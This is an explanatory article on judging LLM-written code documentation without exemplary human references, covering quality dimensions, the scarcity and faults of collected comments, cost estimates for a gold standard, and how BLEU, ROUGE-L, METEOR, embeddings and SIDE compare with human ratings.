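# Evaluating LLM-generated code documentation without exemplary human references

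## Code documentation and what counts as good quality

Code documentation is natural-language text that explains what source code does, how to call it, why its author built it that way and how the parts of a program fit together. It ranges from a one-line description of a function to a manual for a whole product. Programmers used to write nearly all of it by hand, and tended to give it low priority. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to a prompt, now write a good deal of it. *CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) cites industry surveys in which about 31% of developers relied heavily on AI to document code.

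The obvious way to judge a generated description is to compare it with an excellent human-written description of the same code. Such descriptions are scarce, so researchers use substitutes such as ratings, automatic checks and scores from other language models. These do not all measure the same quality. Because a description can be true but useless, or well formatted but false, it helps to separate the qualities before looking at the measures.

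### Kinds of documentation and their readers

The smallest unit of code documentation is the inline comment, a note inside the body of a function that explains how or why a particular statement works. Its reader is a programmer who already has the code open. A docstring describes a whole function, method or class, and sits beside it in the source file. *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (Han, Song et al., 2026) distinguishes comments, which annotate an implementation, from docstrings, which give a self-contained account of an entity's purpose, behaviour, interface and role. In Python the difference is also technical. *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), the language's docstring conventions, defines a docstring as a text string that forms the first statement of a module, function, class or method. Python stores that string with the object, so other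 software can look it up while the program runs.

Tools can also extract docstrings into an application programming interface (API) reference, which lists the functions and classes that a library offers to other programs. Its readers call the code without reading it, so if a docstring omits a detail that a maintainer could find in the next few lines of code, these readers may have no way to work it out.

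Larger texts describe a repository, which is a software project's complete set of files and their history. A repository wiki covers architecture, interactions between modules, data flows and design decisions. Hoang and colleagues, whose CodeWiki system generates such wikis, list readers ranging from stakeholders who want an overview to developers who need implementation detail. They also observe that the same architectural content can be organized in several valid ways, which makes a single reference answer hard to justify. User guides are for people who operate the product and may never see its code. Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) point out in *DoGBench*, a benchmark that tests AI systems on this kind of documentation, that the writer of a guide must judge what those people already know and what they are trying to do.

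Coding agents, programs in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code with little human help, are newer readers of documentation. They have their own kind of documentation, instruction files with names like AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), these files record architectural patterns, testing commands and coding conventions so that developers need not repeat them in every session. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) traced 3,033 interactions with documentation in 557 real coding sessions. Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of these interactions, plans and notes that agents write for their own use for 25.1%, and API references for 1.3%.

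Those shares include writing as well as reading. Counting only consultation and weighting each agent by how common it is lowers the agent-facing share from 60.5% to about half. The method also detects only separate documentation files. Gao and Chen could not observe when an agent read docstrings in a source file it had opened for the code, so their figures do not show that agents ignore docstrings.

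### A small example

The function parse_port turns a piece of text into a port number, which computers use to route network traffic to the right program.

```python
def parse_port(text, default=8080):
    number = int(text)
    if 1 <= number <= 65535:
        return number
    return default
```

It converts the text to a whole number with Python's built-in int(). If the result is from 1 to 65535, the function returns it. Otherwise it returns default, which is 8080 unless the caller supplies another value. Suppose a developer wrote the first docstring below and two language models wrote the others.

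- **Human reference:** "Return the port number in text, or default if it is out of range."
- **Candidate A:** "Return the port number in text, or raise an error if it is out of range."
- **Candidate B:** "Convert text to an integer and use default unless the result lies between 1 and 65535."

Candidate A is false, because the function returns 8080 and raises no error when given the text "70000". Candidate B is true, yet it repeats only three of the reference's fourteen words ("text", "default" and "the"), while A repeats thirteen.

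All three omit that int() raises a ValueError, Python's signal that an argument has an unusable value, when it cannot read the text as an integer. A course page from the University of Vermont demonstrates this with the strings "kumquat" and "5.0". So parse_port("kumquat") stops with an error, which would surprise a caller who assumed that default covered any bad input. The omission is easy to make, because Python's official reference entry for int() mentions ValueError only in connection with a limit on the length of the text. A comparison with the human reference cannot penalise either candidate for this omission, because the reference shares it.

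### Four qualities

Researchers have not settled on what makes documentation good. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) summarises a study by Aghajani and colleagues that identified 162 types of problem in 878 documentation-related artefacts, such as mailing-list threads and issue reports. *AI-Mediated Code Comment Improvement* (2025) cites a literature review that lists 21 quality attributes for comments alone, and adds that what counts as a "good" comment is still disputed. Accuracy, completeness, consistency and standardisation recur often enough to organise the subject.

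**Accuracy** means that the documentation's statements about the code are true. Liu and colleagues audited 1,267 documentation changes by AI agents and found fabricated content, such as non-existent commands or options, in 6.1% of them and technical inaccuracies, such as a wrong default or scope, in 36.6%. In many cases, the agent presented behaviour that holds only under narrow conditions as general.

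The definition is awkward to apply when the code itself is wrong. If the developer of parse_port had meant it to reject out-of-range numbers, Candidate A would describe the intention correctly and the function would have a bug. Bhat, Arawjo and colleagues (2026) note in *A Second Set of Eyes* that most tools for detecting mismatches treat the source code as the ground truth. This convention is workable, but it means that documentation describing buggy behaviour counts as accurate.

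**Completeness** is whether the documentation contains what its reader needs. One way to define this is with a fixed list. Goodger and van Rossum ask that a function's docstring summarise its behaviour and document its arguments, return values, side effects, exceptions and any restrictions on when to call it. *CIDRe* (2025), a measure of comment quality, scores how far the text covers a shorter list: the function's parameters, the exceptions it throws and its return value. All three descriptions of parse_port omit items that the longer list requires.

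A fixed list doesn't account for what the reader needs, though. The int() function also accepts surrounding spaces and single underscores between digits, so parse_port(" 80_80 ") returns 8080. An exhaustive docstring would mention this, but hardly any caller would find it useful. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 31 experienced technical writers, one of whom described an ongoing negotiation with engineers. Both sides wanted complete documentation, but the engineers wanted to explain every button and every possible configuration, while the writer was concerned with the user's workflow.

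Coding agents have different documentation needs. In an experiment reported in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), a language model worked on code with and without a description of it. The description helped in three small, purpose-built codebases where it stated a contract (a rule of intended behaviour) that the code did not enforce. When it only restated readable code, including a real 423-line source file, the model succeeded with or without it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) reports a similar result for whole repositories. Agents followed the instructions in context files well, but repository overviews did not help them, and the files did not generally raise task completion rates.

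The survey *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) describes earlier work in which incorrect documentation significantly hindered models' understanding of code, while missing documentation had minimal effect. This is consistent with the experiment on contracts if the missing text mostly repeated what the code already showed. It is not enough evidence to conclude that completeness never matters to models.

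**Consistency** means that documentation agrees with the current code and with itself. Documentation usually stops agreeing with the code through neglect. *Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, 2025) defines comment inconsistency as what happens when developers modify code without updating its comments. If the developer of parse_port changes its last line so that out-of-range numbers raise an error, Candidate A becomes true and the human reference becomes false, although neither text has changed.

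An outdated statement is also inaccurate, but a separate name is useful because the cause and remedy differ. The statement was correct when written, so a check at that time would have passed. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from pyflow, a tool for analysing programs. Its AGENTS.md file listed a command for running certain tests, which was correct until the tests moved to another folder in July 2026. The file was then edited twice more without the command being corrected. In the paper's experiment, agents used the outdated path in 78 of 80 runs. They nearly always fixed the assigned bug, but none of them corrected the line.

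Documentation can include the correct information and still contradict itself. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, an agent documenting Helm, a tool for installing software on computer clusters, first wrote that version 4 uses a certain method by default for both installing and upgrading. Further down, it correctly explained that releases created with version 3 keep the old method after an upgrade. A reader who stopped after the opening would get the wrong default for those releases. Pages can also contradict each other. Of the audited changes, 13.3% updated one place but left a related one out of date.

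**Standardisation** concerns whether the documentation follows a stated format, style guide or formal standard. Goodger and van Rossum say a one-line docstring should be a phrase that ends in a full stop and gives the function's effect as a command ("Return", not "Returns"). All three descriptions of parse_port follow this convention, including the false one.

| | Human reference | Candidate A | Candidate B |
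|---|---|---|---|
| True of the code | yes | no | yes |
| Identifies the number as a port | yes | yes | no |
| States the permitted range | no | no | yes |
| Explains when the function returns default | yes | no | yes |
| Mentions the ValueError | no | no | no |
| Command form, ending in a full stop | yes | yes | yes |

The same gap between form and truth appears in research instruments. Han and colleagues derived 26 dimensions of quality from an international standard for user documentation and the style guide of GitHub, the code-hosting service. The dimensions include conciseness, clear titles and prominent safety warnings, but none concerns whether a description is true of the code. Format may also affect how people judge everything else. In *Can Developers Prompt?* (Kruse, Puhlfürß and Maalej, 2024), 50 professionals and students generated docstrings with either their own prompts or a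 prepared one. The prepared prompt produced significantly better documentation, which the researchers attributed especially to its consistent format. The study's six rating questions covered matters such as grammar, readability and missing information, but none asked directly whether the documentation was true.

Documentation can also be accurate but incomplete. In another case from Liu and colleagues, an agent correctly documented how to select an older version of Apollo Federation, a system for combining data services, in a library called Strawberry GraphQL. But it didn't explain that a reader would do this to upgrade the library while staying compatible with older Apollo software. Across the audit, 45.5% of changes lacked a step or decision that the reader needed to finish the task, a higher rate than for technical inaccuracy. Because one change can have both faults, the two rates alone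 don't prove that the faults are separate, but the Strawberry case is a clear example of documentation that was incomplete without being inaccurate.

Assessing these qualities also takes different evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) proposes a framework for assessing documentation from the text alone, and leaves out accuracy and completeness on the grounds that nobody can check them without other artefacts. The technical writers interviewed by Bhat and colleagues divide reviews in much the same way. The engineers who built a feature usually review the text for accuracy and completeness, and fellow writers review its language and structure. A reviewer can check conformity to a style guide and find most internal contradictions by reading the text. Checking accuracy also requires the code, and checking completeness requires some idea of who the reader is.

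### Terms of measurement

A *reference* is a human-written text that evaluators compare generated documentation against. A *gold standard* is a set of references that people agree are good enough to serve as model answers. The developer's docstring for parse_port is a reference, but it doesn't mention the ValueError, so it is a doubtful gold standard. A *reference-free measure* scores documentation without comparing it to a reference.

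An *LLM judge* is a language model that researchers prompt to score a text. In Han and colleagues' study, the judge receives a document and the name and definition of a quality, and must return a score from 1 to 5 with evidence for it. A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a human or machine judge scores separately.

*Rank correlation* measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same items, from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (reversed order). Han and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.72 between their LLM judge and human raters. Because rank correlation compares only order, a judge that scored every text one point too high could still reach 1.

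*Inter-rater agreement* is how often raters give the same score, and researchers usually correct it for chance with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two developers each mark 90% of a set of docstrings as accurate. If they marked at random at that rate, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the items. An observed agreement of 91% therefore gives a kappa of only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the raters are right. Two developers who both forget that int() raises a ValueError on non-numeric text will agree that the reference for parse_port is complete.

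## Why model documentation written by people is scarce

A gold standard would need descriptions without gaps like the missing ValueError in parse_port's docstring, and it would need them for enough functions and repositories to test a generator properly. No agreed collection like this exists. Funding could remove some of the obstacles to building one, but not all.

### Much code has no documentation

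In *DocAgent*, Yang, Simoulin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 164 of the most popular Python repositories created on GitHub since the start of 2025. Of the 115,943 functions, methods and classes that could carry a docstring, 27.28% had one. In two-thirds of the repositories, fewer than 30% of these items had docstrings. The docstrings also tended to be short, averaging 30 words or fewer in 62.25% of the repositories, which leaves little room to describe arguments, exceptions and side effects.

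These were young projects, and they may gain documentation as they mature. The survey also gave every item equal weight, although a two-line helper function may not need a docstring. On the other hand, any text at all counted as documentation, so the share of items with *good* documentation must be lower than 27.28%.

Older projects have more documentation to choose from, but most of it still falls short of what dataset builders want. *Code2Doc* (Karaman and Akarsu, 2025) started with 52,069 documented functions from more than 30 widely used projects and kept 25.6% of them. Each function and its documentation had to score at least 6 out of 10 on a weighted average of eight properties, such as clarity and coverage of parameters. The filters also removed test code, very small functions and duplicates, so not all of the rejected documentation was bad. Even the documentation that was kept is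 not a gold standard, because its average score was 6.93 and none of the eight properties is whether the text is true.

### Collected comments are often faulty

Researchers usually obtain references by downloading public code and pairing each function with its existing comment. *Are We Building on the Rock?* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) audited four widely used datasets of this kind. Nine people examined 1,600 sampled pairs and sorted the faults into 12 types. The team then wrote rules to detect each type and ran them on the full datasets.

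| Dataset | Language | Pairs | Any fault | Fault in the comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funcom | Java | 2,149,121 | 65.8% | 40.9% |
| TL-CodeSum | Java | 87,136 | 41.9% | 25.4% |
| CodeSearchNet (Java part) | Java | 496,688 | 37.2% | 36.1% |
| PCSD | Python | 105,540 | 31.2% | 26.5% |

The last column matters most here because the other faults concern the code. Most of the faulty comments resulted from careless extraction. Funcom, for example, kept "returns the high value" but dropped the rest of the sentence, "for an item within a series". Other comments contained stray HTML tags or were placeholders, such as "description of the method" on a method that opens a file. These comments make poor references, but they aren't evidence that developers wrote anything false.

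Later work has blurred this distinction. *An Empirical Study on Distilling ChatGPT for Advancing Code Intelligence Tasks* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) cites the audit as finding that 22.8% of TL-CodeSum comments do not match their code, but in the audit that figure is for summaries that include too much text. The paper also cites a more relevant result from Sun and colleagues, who found that more than a third of the Java comments in CodeSearchNet did not describe the code's core functionality.

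Rules about form cannot catch that problem. In *Optimizing Datasets for Code Summarization*, Vitale, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025) give the example of a method that collects a set of genome features but is summarized as "Invoked AFTER the command is executed." It remained in Funcom after cleaning. Screening by hand helps but still misses some cases. For *CoderEval*, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), experienced developers selected 230 Java functions, partly on the condition that the docstring reflected the implementation. Vitale and colleagues later found 12 cases in which it did not describe the code.

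The best evidence on false statements in documentation comes from *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular, actively maintained projects. A language model flagged apparent contradictions between text and code, and the researchers checked every flagged function by hand. They confirmed contradictions in 211 functions, or about 11%. The true share is probably higher, because nobody checked the functions the model didn't flag. In one case, from the data analysis library pandas, the docstring says that a function records each successful use of a faster calculation engine, but the function only sets a test mode and clears the record.

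Professional programmers also rate collected references poorly. Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, asked 30 of them whether summaries of 210 Java methods were accurate, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The human-written references averaged 3.05. In several studies, raters have preferred generated comments to the originals. The 30 programmers saw only the method, though, so they may have marked down true statements they could not confirm. They rated one reference, which mentioned "spatial solr plugin syntax", a detail from elsewhere in the project, less accurate than a generated summary that said only "build a query from the given string".

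### Several descriptions can be equally good

Even a flawless reference would be only one of many acceptable texts. Candidate B for parse_port, for example, is true despite its different wording. Vitale and colleagues do not count exact matches in their experiments because a summary that differs from the reference may be just as correct, or more so.

Some datasets include alternative descriptions of the same code. Yu and colleagues supply two descriptions of each function, and a dataset by Mastropaolo and colleagues has three equivalent summaries for each of 892 methods. According to Haque and colleagues, however, research on code summaries almost always uses a single reference.

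Two or three alternative references cover very little of what a good writer might produce. If a docstring makes five statements that can appear in any order, and each has two equally clear wordings, there are 2⁵ × 5! = 3,840 possible texts with the same content. Good writers also choose different content, since a maintainer may want the reason for a default value and a caller may want the exceptions. The overall organization of a repository wiki can vary too, as Hoang and colleagues observed.

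A generated text can therefore differ from its reference because it is worse or because it is another good answer, and readers cannot tell which from the amount of difference. This objection is strongest when the standard is a particular wording. Two good docstrings for parse_port may share few words and still both state that out-of-range numbers produce the default, so people can agree more easily on a list of facts than on a model text.

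### Code omits its author's reasons

Nothing in parse_port explains why it returns a default for "70000" instead of raising an error, or why that default is 8080. A later annotator can describe this behaviour but has to guess at the reasons. The project's history might contain an explanation. If it doesn't, only the original developer can supply one, and that person may have left or forgotten.

Other missing information is in the project but outside the function. *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* (2019) used eye tracking to record where 18 developers looked outside the method they were summarising. An annotator who receives only the function lacks that context. Sometimes the repository isn't enough either. Yang and colleagues, the DocAgent team, give the example of code that implements direct preference optimisation, a way of training language models proposed in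 2023. Explaining the idea behind the code requires knowledge of that research.

An annotator who does not know what the code was meant to do can also record a bug as correct behaviour. In Hoppscotch, a TypeScript project, Xu and colleagues found a function that is documented as returning the highest index plus 1 but returns the highest index itself. They could not tell whether the code or the documentation was wrong without detailed knowledge of the project. An annotator who wrote a new reference from the code alone would record the code's behaviour as correct. If the code is wrong, a generated description of the intended behaviour would then lose marks.

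### Public references may be in the training data

Language models are trained on large amounts of public code, including its comments. A model trained on a function's docstring may reproduce it, matching the reference without analyzing what the function does. Yu and colleagues thought this likely enough to recruit 13 engineers to write new descriptions for all 460 functions in their Python and Java benchmark.

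Measured leakage is modest on average. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) reports that across 83 software engineering benchmarks, an average of 4.8% of Python items, 2.8% of Java items and 0.7% of C and C++ items had leaked. But leaked items can distort a score badly. On APPS, a set of programming problems, StarCoder-7B's success rate was 4.9 times as high on leaked problems as on the rest. The averages may understate the risk for docstrings copied from popular repositories, because model developers collect training data from those repositories too.

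Leakage can also happen inside a dataset. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* that TL-CodeSum has exact copies of the same code in its training and test portions, so the training data contains some of the test answers.

Newly written references avoid the problem until someone publishes them. Researchers who collect documentation today may also mistake language model output for human writing. Karaman and Akarsu flagged 2.9% of their final dataset as possibly AI-generated. One of their warning signs was a docstring with at least four of five standard sections (description, parameters, return value, exceptions and examples), which a conscientious human author would also write.

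### What a gold standard would cost

A usable gold standard would need authors who are experienced programmers and know the project, preferably its maintainers. Each item would need several independent references, and someone would have to check each reference against the code and revise it when the code changed.

Published working times allow a rough estimate of the effort involved. For *DevEval*, a code generation benchmark, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) had 13 developers write function descriptions, with one person drafting each and another checking it. This took about 674 hours and produced 2,846 usable descriptions, or about 14 minutes each. For *EvoCodeBench* (2024), developers spent 23 hours writing descriptions and topic labels for 275 functions, or about 5 minutes per function. Checking can take as long as writing. Xu and colleagues spent 5 to 15 minutes checking each function that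 their tool had flagged, and the longer checks usually involved reading other code that the function called.

Suppose the gold standard covers 1,000 functions, 50 from each of 20 repositories, with three references per function. The estimate below uses the slower writing time and the midpoint of the range for checking time. The eight hours for learning each repository are a guess.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
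|---|---|---|
| Learning the projects | 3 authors × 20 repositories × 8 hours | 480 |
| Drafting and first review | 3,000 references × 14 minutes | 700 |
| Checking against related code | 3,000 references × 10 minutes | 500 |
| **Total** | | **1,680** |

At $60 an hour, the rate that Haque and colleagues offered professional Java programmers, this comes to $100,800. With the faster writing time of 5 minutes, the total falls to 1,230 hours and $73,800. The guess about learning time affects the total more. If each author needed a 40-hour week to learn each repository, it would rise to 3,600 hours and $216,000. Upkeep would add to these totals. If a fifth of the functions changed each year, revising and rechecking their 600 references at 24 minutes each would take 240 hours and cost $14,400.

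A large company could afford this, so cost alone doesn't explain why there is no gold standard for function descriptions, though it does explain why researchers who want large datasets fall back on collected comments. Funcom's test portion has more than 90,000 methods. Writing three references for each would take 108,000 hours and cost about $6.5 million, not counting the time needed to learn the projects. The estimate also leaves out repository guides, which are longer and harder to check. Paying writers more would not recover design reasons that nobody wrote down.

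Verified examples of bad documentation also take a lot of work to collect. To test its tool for detecting mismatches between code and documentation, *CASCADE* (2026) reviewed 4,474 Java commits (saved sets of changes) by hand and ended up with 71 confirmed mismatches in runnable code.

Language models could write the references far more cheaply. For the 275 functions in *EvoCodeBench*, GPT-4 produced descriptions and labels in 69 minutes for $3.11. But scoring documentation against those descriptions would partly measure how much it resembles GPT-4's writing, and would penalise a better model for correcting GPT-4's mistakes.

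### Official documentation as a substitute

Some projects have already done most of this work. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has extensive official documentation. Its contributors know the code and can explain their own decisions, and a large community of readers can report mistakes. Commissioning new references seems wasteful when text like this is available.

The accuracy of such documentation is uncertain. Xu and colleagues sampled 20 popular, well-maintained projects and still found contradictions in at least 11% of the functions, including 61 of the 500 Python ones. However, they sampled from source files, and the pandas example is a testing switch that few users would look up. Documentation pages meant for the public may well be more reliable.

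An error rate near 11% in the references would be a serious problem for judging strong models, though it would hardly affect a comparison between a good generator and a terrible one. Suppose 11% of references and 5% of generated descriptions contain a false statement, independently of each other. Only the reference would be wrong in 0.11 × 0.95 ≈ 10.5% of cases, and only the generated text in 0.05 × 0.89 ≈ 4.5%. When exactly one of the two was wrong, it would be the reference about 70% of the time.

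Even when accurate, official documentation usually gives only one version of each description, and a famous library's documentation is especially likely to be in a model's training data. Famous libraries are also unrepresentative. Karaman and Akarsu found more than a thousand acceptable examples in some projects but only a few in many others, so good results on PyTorch would be weak evidence about a company's sparsely documented private code.

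Official documentation is therefore more useful as a source of facts than as a text to imitate. It can supply design reasons that an outside annotator would not find, and evaluators can check its statements against the code before relying on them. CodeWikiBench, the benchmark that accompanies CodeWiki, similarly turns official documentation into a rubric, so a generated wiki can get credit for covering the same points in different words.

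## Comparing generated text with existing comments

The oldest automatic way to score generated documentation is to measure how closely it resembles the comment a developer wrote for the same code. These comments are often poor references, but researchers already have millions of them, and a computer can compare two sentences almost instantly. Most of these measures use only the two texts, but a newer measure, SIDE, compares the generated text with the code and doesn't use the developer's comment.

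### BLEU

The most widely used measure comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed it in *BLEU* (2002) as a quick and inexpensive substitute for having people rate translations. It counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words.

For example, the reference docstring for parse_port is "Return the port number in text, or default if it is out of range." Candidate A copies most of this wording but describes the function incorrectly, while Candidate B describes it correctly in different words.

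The first step is to calculate a precision for each run length from one to four words. This is the number of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, divided by the number of n-grams in the candidate. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it, so a candidate gains nothing by writing "the" five times. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the precisions are:

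| Run length | Candidate A (false) | Candidate B (true) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 13/16 = 0.81 | 3/16 = 0.19 |
| 2 words | 11/15 = 0.73 | 0/15 = 0 |
| 3 words | 9/14 = 0.64 | 0/14 = 0 |
| 4 words | 7/13 = 0.54 | 0/13 = 0 |

The longer runs of words are meant to capture word order. Haque and colleagues give the example of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", which are identical if only single words are compared.

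BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the candidate. Without this penalty, very short texts would score too high. For example, every n-gram in "Return the port number in text" occurs in the reference, so all four precisions are 1, but the candidate has 6 words and the reference has 14. The penalty reduces the candidate's score from 1 to exp(1 − 14/6) = 0.26.

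Candidate A is longer than the reference, so it has no penalty and scores 0.67. Candidate B scores 0, because a single zero makes the product zero. Single-sentence summaries often have no matching run of four words, so researchers usually apply smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive values. One common method adds 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction for runs of two words or more. With this method, Candidate A scores 0.69 and Candidate B scores 0.09, so the false docstring scores about eight times as high as the true one.

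The code plays no part in the calculation, so a change to parse_port that made Candidate A true would leave its score the same.

BLEU also has several versions, which differ in how they smooth and in whether they average sentence scores or pool counts across the test set (corpus BLEU). In *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, Shi and colleagues applied six published versions to the same generated summaries. One model's score ranged from 12.14 to 40.18 on a scale of 0 to 100. Another model, Astattgru, scored higher than CodeNN on corpus BLEU (27.11 to 26.04) but lower on the other five versions. The team also found a bug in a popular software package that could produce scores above 700%. Some papers had compared their results with scores copied from papers that used a different version, so their claimed improvements may not be real.

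### ROUGE-L, METEOR and embeddings

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Candidate A shares a sequence of 13 words with the reference. That is 13/16 of the candidate (precision) and 13/14 of the reference (recall), and the score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.87. Candidate B scores 0.13 because its longest shared sequence is only two words, "text" and "default", as "the" comes in a different place.

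METEOR matches single words but allows more variation in wording. If a word has no exact match, it checks for one with the same stem, such as "returns" for "return", and then for a synonym. It weights recall more than precision and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered.

Measures that count overlapping words treat every word as equally important. Haque and colleagues point out that replacing "delete" with "add" changes the meaning of a summary, while replacing it with "remove" hardly does, yet a measure of exact overlap penalises both equally. A synonym list helps with single words but not with phrases. For example, Haque and colleagues consider "gracefully shutdown the application" and "exits the event", both from the same dataset, very similar in meaning, although the only word they share is "the".

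Embedding similarity is meant for such cases. A language model converts each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The model has learned from large amounts of text to give similar vectors to sentences that people use in similar ways. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. SentenceBERT is a widely used model of this kind.

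Embedding similarity would probably give Candidate B a fairer score than BLEU does. It may not lower Candidate A's score much, since A is about the same subject as the reference and differs from it in one clause.

### SIDE, a measure that reads the code

SIDE scores how well a summary suits the code, without comparing the summary with the developer's comment. Mastropaolo, Di Penta and two colleagues trained it, as described in *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023). They took a language model already trained on general English text and trained it further on examples that each contained a Java method, a suitable summary and an unsuitable one. This training moved the vector for the method closer to the vector for the suitable summary and further from the vector for the unsuitable one. The SIDE score is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the code and a new summary, and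 ranges from −1 to 1.

The suitable summaries were the methods' original comments. So although SIDE needs no reference when it scores a text, it learned what a good summary looks like from the same kind of collected comments that make doubtful references. In 164,923 sets, the unsuitable summary was a comment from another method, chosen at random. In another 61,001, it was a comment from inside the same method that described less than a quarter of the method's statements. Adding these inside comments made almost no difference to the results.

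SIDE learned to separate relevant summaries from irrelevant or partial ones. Candidate A is neither irrelevant nor partial, since it covers the whole function but gets one detail wrong. SIDE's training therefore gives little reason to expect that it can detect a plausible false statement.

SIDE does help when the reference is bad. In one of the team's examples, the developer's comment said only that the method was not yet documented. The generated summary was good but looked nothing like the comment, so the reference-based measures scored it low. Its SIDE score was 0.91, close to the 0.88 (out of 1) that developers gave it. In another example, the generated summary was identical to the reference, so it got top marks on the reference-based measures. Developers thought it was poor, and its SIDE score was 0.15.

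But comparison with the reference was sometimes more accurate than SIDE. SIDE gave 0.87 to a correct summary that developers rated low because it was so generic, and it gave a low score to one they liked. Mastropaolo and Di Penta therefore recommend using both types of measure. Across 40 measures, SIDE had the strongest association with developers' ratings. The second strongest was a count of how many words in the summary nearly match words in the code, so part of what SIDE captures may just be the use of the right names.

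### Agreement with human ratings

Most of what researchers know about these measures comes from two sets of human ratings. Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021) collected the first from 226 people for *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*. Each survey showed six Java methods, each with six unlabeled summaries, one by the original developer and five by different generators. Participants rated conciseness, fluency and content adequacy from 0 to 5, and overall quality from 0 to 100. Not everyone finished, but the survey produced 6,253 evaluations.

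Researchers often claim progress based on a small rise in BLEU, so Roy and colleagues studied how large a rise has to be before people notice an improvement. Differences of less than 2 points on the 100-point scale did not reliably correspond to better summaries. For differences of 2 to 5 points, METEOR and chrF, which compares runs of characters, were reliable, but corpus BLEU was not.

The second set comes from Haque and colleagues, who asked 30 professional programmers about 210 Java methods. For each method, a programmer first rated either the generated summary or the developer's for accuracy, completeness and conciseness. The programmer then saw the other summary and rated how far they agreed that the two were similar. The dataset therefore has separate ratings for quality and for similarity to the reference. Two programmers gave the same similarity score 46% of the time and differed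 by one point, on a four-point scale, another 42% of the time. The researchers averaged the scores for each summary to reduce the noise in individual ratings.

*Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (Robinson and Kummerfeld, 2025) recomputed the older measures on both datasets and added newer embedding models. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings. BLEU-A averages over runs of one to four words.

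| Measure | Compares the summary with | Overall quality (Roy) | Similarity to the reference (Haque) | Accuracy (Haque) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | reference | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| BLEU-A | reference | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| METEOR | reference | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| SentenceBERT | reference | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| SIDE | code | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| voyage-code-3 (best embedding) | reference | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

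SIDE and voyage-code-3 outperform BLEU-A on overall quality by a statistically significant margin. An LLM judge reached 0.47 on the same ratings, which is not significantly better than voyage-code-3.

These correlations can be converted into how often a measure would correctly identify which of two randomly chosen summaries people rated higher. If the measure's scores and the human ratings are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.28 means the measure is right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.43 corresponds to about 65%, and 0.81 to about 81%. BLEU-A is therefore a weak guide to which of two docstrings is better, and even the best embedding is wrong about a third of the time.

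The exact values depend on the calculation. For similarity, Haque and colleagues reported 0.72 for BLEU-A and 0.80 for ROUGE-L, far above the recomputed 0.55 and 0.47, while METEOR was 0.75 in both calculations. The two teams used different software for BLEU, which may explain part of its drop. ROUGE-L's low position in the table is therefore less certain than the broader finding that all these measures correlate only weakly or moderately with quality.

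The ratings also come from summaries that predate current language models. Haque and colleagues tested a single generator that was already behind the state of the art in 2022, and Roy and colleagues' summaries are also from older systems. Older systems make crude mistakes, such as describing the wrong operation. When all the candidates are fluent and on topic, they differ in details like the behaviour of one branch, which word overlap is badly suited to finding.

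### Why similarity is easier to predict

BLEU-A has a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings of similarity and 0.28 with ratings of overall quality. For voyage-code-3, the correlations are 0.81 and 0.43. Both correlate more strongly with similarity, mainly because people who rate similarity compare the generated summary with the reference, as these measures do. People who rate quality judge how well the summary serves someone reading the code, and the reference may be a poor guide to that. SIDE, which does not use the reference, correlates more strongly with quality (0.38) than with similarity (0.32).

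Since the figures for quality and similarity come from different datasets, some of the gap could be due to the methods or the raters. The accuracy column avoids this problem because the same programmers rated the accuracy and similarity of the same summaries. The gap remains, with correlations falling from 0.55 for similarity to 0.33 for accuracy with BLEU-A, and from 0.81 to 0.62 with voyage-code-3. Even the programmers' similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.55 with their accuracy ratings, so embeddings that matched those similarity ratings perfectly would still measure accuracy imperfectly.

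The accuracy figures may overstate how well the measures detect inaccuracy. In Haque and colleagues' data, ratings of accuracy and completeness correlate at 0.87, so summaries that seemed incomplete usually seemed inaccurate too. A measure that only detected missing content would still appear to track accuracy fairly well.

Reference quality also matters. Robinson and Kummerfeld divided Haque and colleagues' data by reference quality and found that the different kinds of measure performed about equally well with medium and good references. With poor references, the overlap and embedding measures did much worse.

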